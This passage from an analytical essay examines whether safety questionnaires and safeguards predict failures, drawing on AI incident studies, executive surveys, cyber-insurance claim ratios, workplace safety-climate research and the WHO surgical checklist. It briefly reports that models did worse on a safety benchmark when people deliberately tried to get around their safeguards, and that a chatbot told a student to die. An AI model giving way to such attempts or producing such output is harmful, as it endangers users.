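Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, come closer to the subject of a typical questionnaire, because they examined whether organisations had safeguards such as monitoring. They selected 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They then used automated searches for keywords, together with the database's other information, to judge whether each organisation had done what three sets of rules call for. One of the rules, in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. The results differed greatly depending on who had discovered the failure:

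| Who discovered the failure | Incidents | Met the EU monitoring duty at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Outsiders, such as journalists, users or regulators | 456 | about 24 (5.3%) |

A reader could easily take this as proof that monitoring prevents failures. It can't be, because every system in the table failed. About 45 of the 480 incidents, or 9%, came with evidence of monitoring. What that implies depends on how many of all AI systems have such monitoring, which the study can't tell us. If the systems are equally heavily used:

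- if 30% of all systems have monitoring, monitored systems fail about a quarter as often as the others
- if 9% have it, they fail equally often
- if 3% have it, monitored systems fail more than three times as often

The same 480 incidents are compatible with all three.

The method also explains part of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3%. Mumtaz and colleagues decided whether an organisation had met the monitoring duty by looking for certain keywords and checking how the incident was detected. Detection by internal monitoring therefore counted as evidence that the organisation had met the duty.

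The gap was smaller under a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, at 95.8% against 58.1%. That framework covers more than monitoring, and many organisations did well on it because they had withdrawn or suspended the faulty system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. Doing so is sensible after a failure, but it doesn't show that the organisation was careful beforehand.

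The reports are also a poor record of what happened inside these organisations. A journalist writing about a biased hiring tool may not know whether its maker monitored it, so missing keywords are weak evidence that the maker didn't. The incidents also go back to 2020, but the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so some of the organisations couldn't have been under the duty.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 incidents is a small number, that organisations with monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses failures that companies find and fix privately. They still use the 24 incidents to project that compliance with the EU duty could rise from below 10% to above 85%, though they warn that the projection isn't causal. Such a rise would mean more evidence of monitoring, but not necessarily fewer failures.

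*Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 incidents with what companies had told investors beforehand, as a test of prediction should. US law requires publicly traded companies to disclose important risks. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next report. Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society. For example, Alphabet's reports covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

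This study also includes only incidents, so it can't show whether companies that disclosed a risk later had fewer failures. They might have had more, since the companies most exposed to a risk have the most reason to warn investors. A general warning is also becoming less informative, because the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Still, the 2% suggests that if questionnaire writers choose questions based on what could cost the company money, high scorers may have said almost nothing about the harm they could do to everyone else.

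### Transparency fell and incidents rose

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025, while incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 to 362. It doesn't claim that one caused the other, but readers could easily connect them. A third year of data makes that harder:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
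|---|---|---|---|
| Average transparency score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Recorded incidents | 149 | 233 | 362 |

Recorded incidents rose by 56% in the year that the average transparency score rose and by 55% in the year that it fell. The average fell mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies.

Even a perfect match between the two trends wouldn't show that less transparent companies fail more often. Suppose the industry consisted of two companies:

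| | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Incidents in 2024 | Incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 76 | 55 | 150 | 240 |
| Company B | 40 | 25 | 83 | 122 |
| Industry | average 58 | average 40 | total 233 | total 362 |

The industry's figures are the same as the real ones, but the more transparent company has about twice as many incidents as the other in both years. Swapping the two companies' incident counts would give the less transparent one more incidents without changing the bottom row. Researchers would need to compare companies within the same year and account for how many people use each one's products.

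Many recorded incidents also have little to do with how much a model's developer discloses. The report's examples include scammers who used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and others who copied the website of a bankrupt fabric shop. Matching such cases to a developer would be difficult, and inconsistent records make it harder. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, categorise and report incidents differently, which limits comparisons between them.

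*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the same rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the count would also rise if people used AI more or journalists paid more attention to it, even if the systems stayed equally safe.

### What executives say about their own companies

Surveys of companies include those with few or no problems, so they seem to fill this gap in the incident databases. The best-known figure comes from Infosys, an Indian technology company. Its web page *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* states that good practice "leads to a 39% drop in incident costs".

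In March and April 2025, Infosys surveyed 1,500 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of more than $1 billion for its report *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*. It scored their answers on trust, risk mitigation, governance and sustainability, with one or two questions on each subtopic. Only 25 companies met the standards in all four areas. These "leaders" reported 39% lower costs per incident and 18% less severe damage than companies with lower scores.

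The 39% difference is fragile because it is based on only 25 companies. If each company counts equally, an extra loss at one leader of about ten times the other companies' average would erase it (25 × 0.39 = 9.75). A few very expensive incidents could easily account for most of the costs of AI failures, so another survey might find a very different figure.

The same executives also reported both their companies' safeguards and their losses. Suppose two companies have identical safeguards and each loses $1 million. An optimistic executive at the first reports excellent safeguards and remembers losing $600,000, while a gloomier one at the second reports gaps and the full $1 million. The survey would show that the company with better reported safeguards lost 40% less, although the only difference was who answered. Infosys tried to reduce this problem by asking about facts, such as which safety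 measures a company uses. But executives can be wrong about those too, and the losses were still their own estimates. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2021), 55% of respondents overestimated how mature their responsible AI programmes were.

The timing is a further problem. The executives described their practices in 2025 and their incidents over the previous two years, so the survey can't show that good practice came first. Infosys itself suggests that companies improve after experiencing incidents. Some of its other results also point the other way:

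- Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams.
- Companies with higher scores had generally experienced five or more types of incident, compared with three or fewer for those with lower scores, although Infosys says the very best had fewer.

Infosys reasonably explains that companies with larger teams run more AI projects and notice more problems. But if such differences can explain a result that doesn't suit Infosys, other differences between companies could also explain the 39%. The full report says its correlations "can be explained in several ways", while the web page says "leads to". Infosys sells services that help companies become leaders in responsible AI, so it benefits if customers believe the stronger claim. The data may still be correct, but buyers have good reason to want the result repeated by someone without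 a commercial interest in it.

Surveys give very different figures for how common AI incidents are. In the Infosys survey, 95% of executives reported at least one kind of problem in two years. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. McKinsey's definition required harm such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, while Infosys also counted inaccurate predictions. An insurer that used the Infosys figure as its base rate would expect about 12 times as many incidents as one that used McKinsey's.

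The McKinsey survey also shows that belief in safeguards can grow without a fall in reported incidents. The share of respondents who said responsible AI policies had reduced their number of incidents rose from 17% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, but the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%. Among organisations that reported incidents, the proportion with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Some of the 25% may have been thinking of smaller problems or earlier years. Others were probably giving their impression of what the policies ought to do.

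*Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 85% of a panel of 20 experts agreed with the claim in its title. Many of them added that it depends on what "mature" and "failure" mean. Their reasoning may be sound, but the 85% figure measures expert opinion, not how often AI systems failed.

### When testers check the answers

Researchers can learn something without waiting for a system to fail by testing it and comparing the results with its documents. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did this with software that recognises emotions in faces. The art installation RIOT used the original software to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression.

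*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to certify the emotion-recognition system with the Fraunhofer catalog. The assessors concluded that the system fell short of the requirements. Because nobody maintained the original software any more, the researchers then rebuilt it from its documents and tested the copy. The copy picked the correct emotion out of four about 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The documents had mainly reported this kind of accuracy.

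The software divides 100% among the four emotions and picks the one with the largest share. In the tests, the largest share was typically only about 27%, so even the correct answers were nearly four-way ties. The accuracy figures did not show this, and a person using the software could not have told a reliable answer from a lucky one. This result comes from the copy, which matched the original's documented behaviour, but the original's largest shares could have been higher or lower.

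They then improved the software and its training data, which shows that an assessment can lead to real changes. Accuracy rose to 68.2% and average confidence to 78.7%, and they concluded that the new version met the catalog's requirements for reliability and fairness. Their own figures give reasons for doubt:

- The software was right for only 45.6% of faces aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers had set a minimum of 60% for the system as a whole.
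- If the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same images, the software was about ten points too confident. The old version had been far too unsure of itself, and the new one may have the opposite fault.

Autischer and colleagues openly report the result for older people. They explain that they couldn't find more training images and that older people weren't the installation's main audience, and they say the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This is defensible for an art installation, but someone who saw only that the software had passed on fairness would not know that it was wrong about most older faces. The researchers also built the system, chose the thresholds and judged the result.

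This is one case, and nobody counted failures after the improved software went into use. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that testing can reveal problems that documents miss, but it relies on the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework, would be a good source of further cases because it combines questions about process with technical tests. Researchers could check whether systems with better answers on fairness also have smaller differences in error rates between groups.

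Comparing the big AI developers this way is harder because they rarely publish results from the same safety tests. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models from 2025 and found that almost all the developers reported results on common tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests on a list covering fairness, security and truthfulness.

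A model's rating also depends on the test. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. A developer could therefore truthfully answer that its model had passed a safety test, even if an assessor who ran the tougher version found that its defences were weak.

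### Why insurers can't settle it yet

Insurers could eventually provide the best evidence, because they hold customers' answers and pay their claims. But in mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, had to survey its members for their opinions. *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), from the Australian and New Zealand insurance institute ANZIIF, attributes this to the absence of credible underwriting and claims data. The survey covered whether customers were already using AI in ways that could lead to claims, how well they managed the risks, and how large the losses might be.

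The answers can help insurers decide which risks to investigate. But they can't show whether customers with better safeguards make fewer claims, because the insurers estimated both the quality of the safeguards and the size of the losses.

Part of the difficulty is that AI failures can fall under many ordinary insurance policies. The survey's four scenarios were bad professional advice, a defective product, an injured passenger in a self-driving car, and a computer system that stops working. Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot, gives a client the wrong tax advice and gets sued. The insurer may record this as an ordinary professional negligence claim without mentioning AI, in which case even thousands of such claims wouldn't help anyone test a questionnaire.

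Insurers could start collecting the data for this comparison now by asking on every claim form whether AI contributed to the loss, and by keeping each customer's original questionnaire answers and some measure of how much the customer used AI. They would still have to wait for results, because some errors, such as bad tax advice, may not be discovered for years. Competing insurers would probably also have to pool their records, since one company may see only a few AI claims in each line of business.

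Careful companies also have a reason to want these figures. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government safety statistics, even the most responsible company in a sector will get the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one.

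## How well have questionnaires predicted failures in other fields?

Cyber insurers have records of customers' answers to security questions and of the claims some of those customers later filed, but AI insurers lack such records. Researchers have also compared workers' answers about safety with injuries, and counted deaths before and after hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Some answers are associated with fewer failures, but the associations are often weak, and a form that nearly everyone completes may change very little.

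### Cyber insurance answers and claims

Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, has companies complete a security self-assessment with hundreds of questions. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), its analysts compared the answers with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted incidents that customers had reported but that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no item, they calculated a ratio:

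ratio = share of "no" companies with a claim / share of "yes" companies with a claim

A ratio of 2 means that companies answering no were twice as likely to have a claim. If the ratio is below 1, the companies with the good answer had more claims. These are some of the results:

| What the company says it does | Ratio | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that automatically enforce system settings | 5.58 | 96% |
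| Uses software to manage administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aims to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Requires multifactor login for all remote access | 1.25 | not given |
| Requires it for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | not given |
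| Requires it for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 | not given |

Multifactor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password. None of the three questions about it predicted much alone, but companies that answered yes to all three did better than those that had not adopted these measures, with a ratio of 1.44. This makes sense because an attacker who finds one unprotected way in doesn't need the others.

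The strongest item describes software that automatically reverses an employee's change to a security setting. Because this doesn't depend on anyone remembering a policy, a "yes" is better evidence of what happens every day than a "yes" to a question about having a policy would be.

A question may also predict failures better if it sets a standard that is hard to meet. The question about high-severity flaws had a higher ratio than the one about critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. Only 24% of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and a company that deals so quickly with the second most serious group is probably well run in other ways.

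However, a more demanding question isn't always a better one. An item about basic security monitoring had a ratio of 2.19, while one that also required five more capabilities, such as round-the-clock operation, had a ratio of only 1.56. A company with four of the five would have to answer no, as would a company with none, so the "no" group probably included some well-protected companies.

All of these are process questions. Even the ones about fixing flaws record the company's target time, not how long the repairs took. AI questionnaires also consist mostly of process questions, so it is encouraging that answers to some of the questions above were associated with large differences in claims.

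### A strong item can miss most failures

About 9.6% of the companies had an incident during the year. If that rate applies to the companies that answered each question, 1,000 companies would divide roughly like this:

| Item | Companies answering no | Companies answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces settings automatically | 40 companies, 18 with a claim (45%) | 960 companies, 78 with a claim (8%) |
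| Aims to fix high-severity flaws in seven days | 760 companies, 84 with a claim (11%) | 240 companies, 12 with a claim (5%) |

The first question identifies a few companies that are very likely to have a claim, but four in five claims come from companies that answered yes to it. The second question has a much lower ratio but is better at finding the safest companies. An insurer would want to ask both, perhaps refusing cover to companies that answer no to the first and offering a discount to those that answer yes to the second.

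### How far to trust the ratios

Marsh McLennan gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the ratios. This omission matters most for the top item, because only 4% of companies answered no. With 1,000 companies, a ratio of 5.58 would have a plausible range of about 3.7 to 8.3, so the item would still be clearly related to claims. With 250 companies, the range would be about 2.5 to 12. The ratios below 1 are less convincing. If half of 1,000 companies answered yes, a ratio of 0.85 would have a plausible range of about 0.6 to 1.2, so the ratio is no reason to think that multifactor login attracts attackers.

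The analysts also studied each control separately and didn't adjust for industry. Educational institutions had an incident rate of 18.8%, compared with 7.0% for manufacturers. They were also less likely to manage administrator rights with software (16% against 35%). If a sample contained equal numbers of both and the software had no effect, organizations without it would still have more claims, because a larger share of them are in education. The ratio would be about 1.3. A difference in industry like this couldn't explain a ratio of 2.92, but it could easily explain the 1.25 for remote login.

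The ratios also can't be multiplied, because they come from studying one control at a time. Companies that neglect one precaution often neglect others, so the ratios partly measure the same neglect. A company that answers no to the top two questions therefore isn't 16 times (5.58 × 2.92) as likely to have a claim.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the academic review of 18 studies, makes this criticism of the Marsh McLennan analysis and gives an example. In another company's data, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor login doesn't help a company restore its files after an attack, so the difference is probably because companies that use it are better prepared in general and have working backups too.

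Marsh McLennan also doesn't say whether companies answered the questions before or after their incidents. Some may have bought protection because of an attack, as many Israeli firms in the survey by Gandal and colleagues probably did, and that would make a useful precaution look less effective than it is.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells advice on cyber risk and planned to use the ratios in a model for estimating customers' losses. But the results didn't all favor what the industry was already recommending. Multifactor login, one of the three controls that insurers mentioned most, did poorly.

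### Everyone learns to answer yes

Two years later, Marsh repeated the exercise with thousands of organisations. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event, a ratio of only 1.15. The announcement doesn't mention adjusting for industry or size, and without that adjustment, a gap this small could easily come from other differences between the organisations.

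Rehearsals might still help. Marsh suggests that planning for a breach encourages better security in general, since a team that practises may find weaknesses before an attacker does. But a well-funded security team is also more likely to hold rehearsals.

Meanwhile, many of the old questions had become less useful. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with a target for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between 2023 and 2025. Adoption of multifactor login approached 90% to 100%, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that it has therefore become less useful for telling companies apart.

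Companies had a strong reason to answer yes, because insurers had made some of these controls a condition of cover. Many will have adopted effective protection, as insurers wanted, but others may have done only the minimum needed to answer yes. We can't tell from the answers alone which companies did which. Part of the rise may also come from changes in the questions, which Marsh updates as threats change.

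Answers about how fully a company used a control were still linked to its chance of a breach. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with software for detecting and responding to attacks was linked to a 10% lower chance of a breach. If every step has the same effect, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower the chance by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Phishing-resistant multifactor login was linked to a 9% lower chance than other kinds. For staff training, Help Net Security reports that up-to-date content and realistic exercises mattered more than the number of sessions.

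The academic review reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. Reducing the number of ways into a company's systems was the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly. How companies implemented a control mattered more than whether they had it. One study found that multifactor login reduced the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, far more than the Marsh McLennan ratios suggest for whole companies. Part of the gap could be because companies used multifactor login inconsistently, but they may also have faced more sophisticated attackers.

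*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also compares questionnaires with outsiders' scans of the parts of a company's network that are visible from the internet. Scans give better data than questionnaires but cover only a small part of the network, whereas questionnaires cover all of it. One insurer found that companies running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. In several of the studies, scores that combined many indicators predicted incidents better than single indicators did. This somewhat supports using total scores, but the best-known example comes from BitSight, which tested its own score.

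### What AI insurers could copy

An AI insurer could calculate the same ratios once it had enough claims, but it would need more customers if recorded AI failures are rarer than cyber incidents.

The cyber results suggest how to write better questions about AI systems. "Does your release system automatically block a version that fails its bias test?" should be more informative than "Do you test for bias?", because a company could run the test and ignore the result. It might be even better to ask what share of the company's AI systems the automatic block covers.

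The ratios won't transfer to AI systems. Cyber attackers reuse the same methods against thousands of companies, so one precaution can prevent many incidents. A recommender that treats older shoppers unfairly and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice have less in common, so a question that predicts one failure may be useless for predicting the other.

AI also changes faster than security software. When Marsh McLennan published its ratios, the claims behind them were only about two years old, but newer tools had already superseded the software described in one of its strongest items. An AI developer could replace its model several times in two years. Questions about how a company handles change, such as whether it repeats its tests after every update, should stay relevant longer than questions about a particular technique, but insurers would still need to recalculate their ratios often.

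### Workplace safety surveys

Many employers ask workers how seriously the company takes safety, for example whether managers would stop a job that had become dangerous. Researchers call the workers' shared view "safety climate". They usually average the answers for a team or worksite and compare the average with the number of injuries there.

In *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies' results), Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that a group's shared view of workplace safety was more strongly related to accidents and injuries than an individual worker's view. But they didn't separate injuries that happened before the survey from those that happened afterwards, and only the later ones can show whether the survey predicts injuries.

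Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated injuries that happened after the questionnaire from those that happened before it. Better answers went with fewer injuries in both cases. The correlation was −0.24 for later injuries, based on 11 results, and slightly stronger for past injuries, at −0.29, based on ten results.

A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If half of all worksites have a bad year for injuries, a correlation of this size means that roughly 62% of the lower-scoring half do, compared with 38% of the higher-scoring half. A safety inspector could use the scores to decide which sites to visit first, but many dangerous sites would have good scores.

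The researchers call the difference between the two correlations very small, and the plausible ranges overlap almost completely. Clarke's earlier meta-analysis (2006) found the reverse, a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with past ones (−0.22), although it mixed individual and group results. The relationship probably runs in both directions. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of the company's safety, so survey answers partly reflect accidents that managers already know about.

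If a site has had five injuries this year, its managers already know that something is wrong. A survey is useful as a further warning only if its answers add something to the injury records. The correlations don't show whether they do, because each compares only survey answers and injuries. A study of AI questionnaires should check whether the score predicts failures better than the company's past failures do.

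### Managers matter more than procedures

The best-supported predictor of later injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30. It was the only topic for which Beus and colleagues could expect a negative correlation in nearly all workplaces.

Groups of workers that rated their safety procedures more highly went on to have slightly more injuries, not fewer, with a correlation of 0.19. This is based on only four results covering 96 groups, and there may be no relationship at all. It is still a reason for caution about AI questionnaires, which contain many questions about procedures. The cybersecurity questions that predicted better were about specific measures, while the workers may have been giving a general opinion of their company's rules.

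Some surveys also ask how dangerous the job is. Roofers with an excellent manager could still truthfully say that their work is dangerous. In Beus and colleagues' analysis, answers to such questions had a correlation of −0.47 with past injuries, stronger than for the surveys as a whole. This figure comes from just 28 groups. Adding such questions could make a survey look more accurate while making it a worse measure of how well the company manages safety. An AI questionnaire that mixes questions about safeguards with questions about stakes has the same problem.

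The injury counts are unreliable too. A US government audit suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment. A company whose workers are afraid to report injuries might therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries, and a survey that measured the climate accurately would seem to predict injuries poorly.

### A score that expired in three months

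Beus and colleagues found that the surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (2014), Bergman, Payne and colleagues studied this directly at a large chemical company. They linked 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites in 12 countries to more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before the survey and the two years after it.

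The survey predicted the more severe incidents for only three months, but it predicted less serious ones for longer. A researcher who counted severe incidents over a full year, as many do, would have concluded that the survey couldn't predict them. In Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, Bergman said the survey had "basically no predictive power" from four months onward.

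The three-month limit comes from one company, and severe incidents are so rare that 42 sites may be too few to detect a weak relationship. Other workplaces could have a different limit, but the reasons for having one should apply widely, since managers leave, equipment changes and workers respond to new accidents.

A good result can also be badly wrong. Boskeljon-Horst, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Air Force, describes work by Antonsen in which a favourable safety survey came before a critical incident. This case shows why a manager shouldn't cancel an inspection because of a good score, though one case can't show that good scores cause accidents or usually precede them.

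AI companies could borrow the practice of asking many employees instead of one compliance officer. Engineers could say anonymously whether they feel able to report a safety problem, or whether managers have delayed a release because of one. The average of their answers would probably be harder to manipulate than a single official answer.

However, factory workers see the hazards every day and may be injured themselves, while an engineer who builds a benefits system may never meet the people it wrongly turns away. Even honest answers from the whole team could therefore miss serious harm. Companies would also need to survey staff who handle complaints, or the people affected.

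An AI system's scores may become outdated even sooner than the chemical company's, because a new model can immediately change how the system behaves. A company should at least repeat the affected questions after each major update.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The checklist is meant to prevent harm, whereas an insurer's questionnaire is meant to predict it, so the checklist is good evidence on whether making people complete a form reduces failures.

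Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by almost half. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, and in 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

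Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. They covered more than 215,000 operations and found almost no change:

| | Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
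| First study | 8 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 101 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Checklists may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, where the odds of death could plausibly have fallen by as much as 20% or risen by 3%. Across so many operations, even a modest benefit would save many lives. But the study was large enough to rule out a fall as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

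### Why Ontario was different

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without properly doing the checks. Ontario hospitals put their own checklist use at 92% of operations at first and at least 98% after June 2010, but the province had not required any formal team training. In a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. More recently, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations.

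In the Dutch study, patients whose checklists were fully completed had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before the checklist was introduced. Patients without a completed checklist had 57% higher odds. This pattern could appear even if completing the checklist had no effect, because a team trying to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip the form, which would put the sickest patients in the second group.

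AI questionnaires could produce the same illusion. A well-funded team with a simple product and plenty of time will probably give complete answers, while a team rushing out a risky product may leave half the form blank. If the second product fails more often, the blanks may help predict failures, but making the team fill them in wouldn't necessarily make the product safer.

The lead researchers of both studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and his co-author Justin Dimick argued that the large benefits were reported mostly in before-and-after comparisons and in selected hospitals or patients. Surgical deaths were already falling, so a difference between the two periods may be due to other improvements. A randomised trial in two hospitals found fewer complications but no statistically clear fall in deaths, and it excluded patients whose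 teams hadn't followed the checklist.

Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that the Ontario study was done too soon and included many outpatients, such as people having eye surgery, who rarely die from their operations. The second objection is only partly convincing, because Urbach and colleagues also examined inpatients separately. Their risk of death fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could have been chance.

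Haynes and Gawande had stronger evidence from Scotland, where deaths among surgical inpatients fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. There was no such fall among patients who didn't have surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a training and coaching programme had a 22% fall in deaths, but there was no overall effect across the state. The hospitals that finished the programme may have been the ones most determined to improve.

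The checklist probably helps when hospitals also change how their teams work, but a mandate alone probably does much less. Haynes and Gawande accept that it is hard to separate the checklist's effect from that of the training around it. This suggests that a regulator who required every AI company to complete ALTAI could soon report 98% compliance without knowing whether any system had become safer.

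A surgical team goes through the checklist for every operation, so the answers describe the patient on the table, an advantage most AI questionnaires lack. For AI, a short list before each release, with questions such as who tested this version and who can withdraw it, would resemble the surgical checklist more than a long annual form does.

The Ontario results were difficult to interpret because every hospital in the province adopted the checklist within about two years, which left no lasting comparison group. A government that plans to make an AI questionnaire compulsory could make its effect easier to measure by introducing the requirement in stages, choosing at random which companies go first, and counting failures among all of them from the start.
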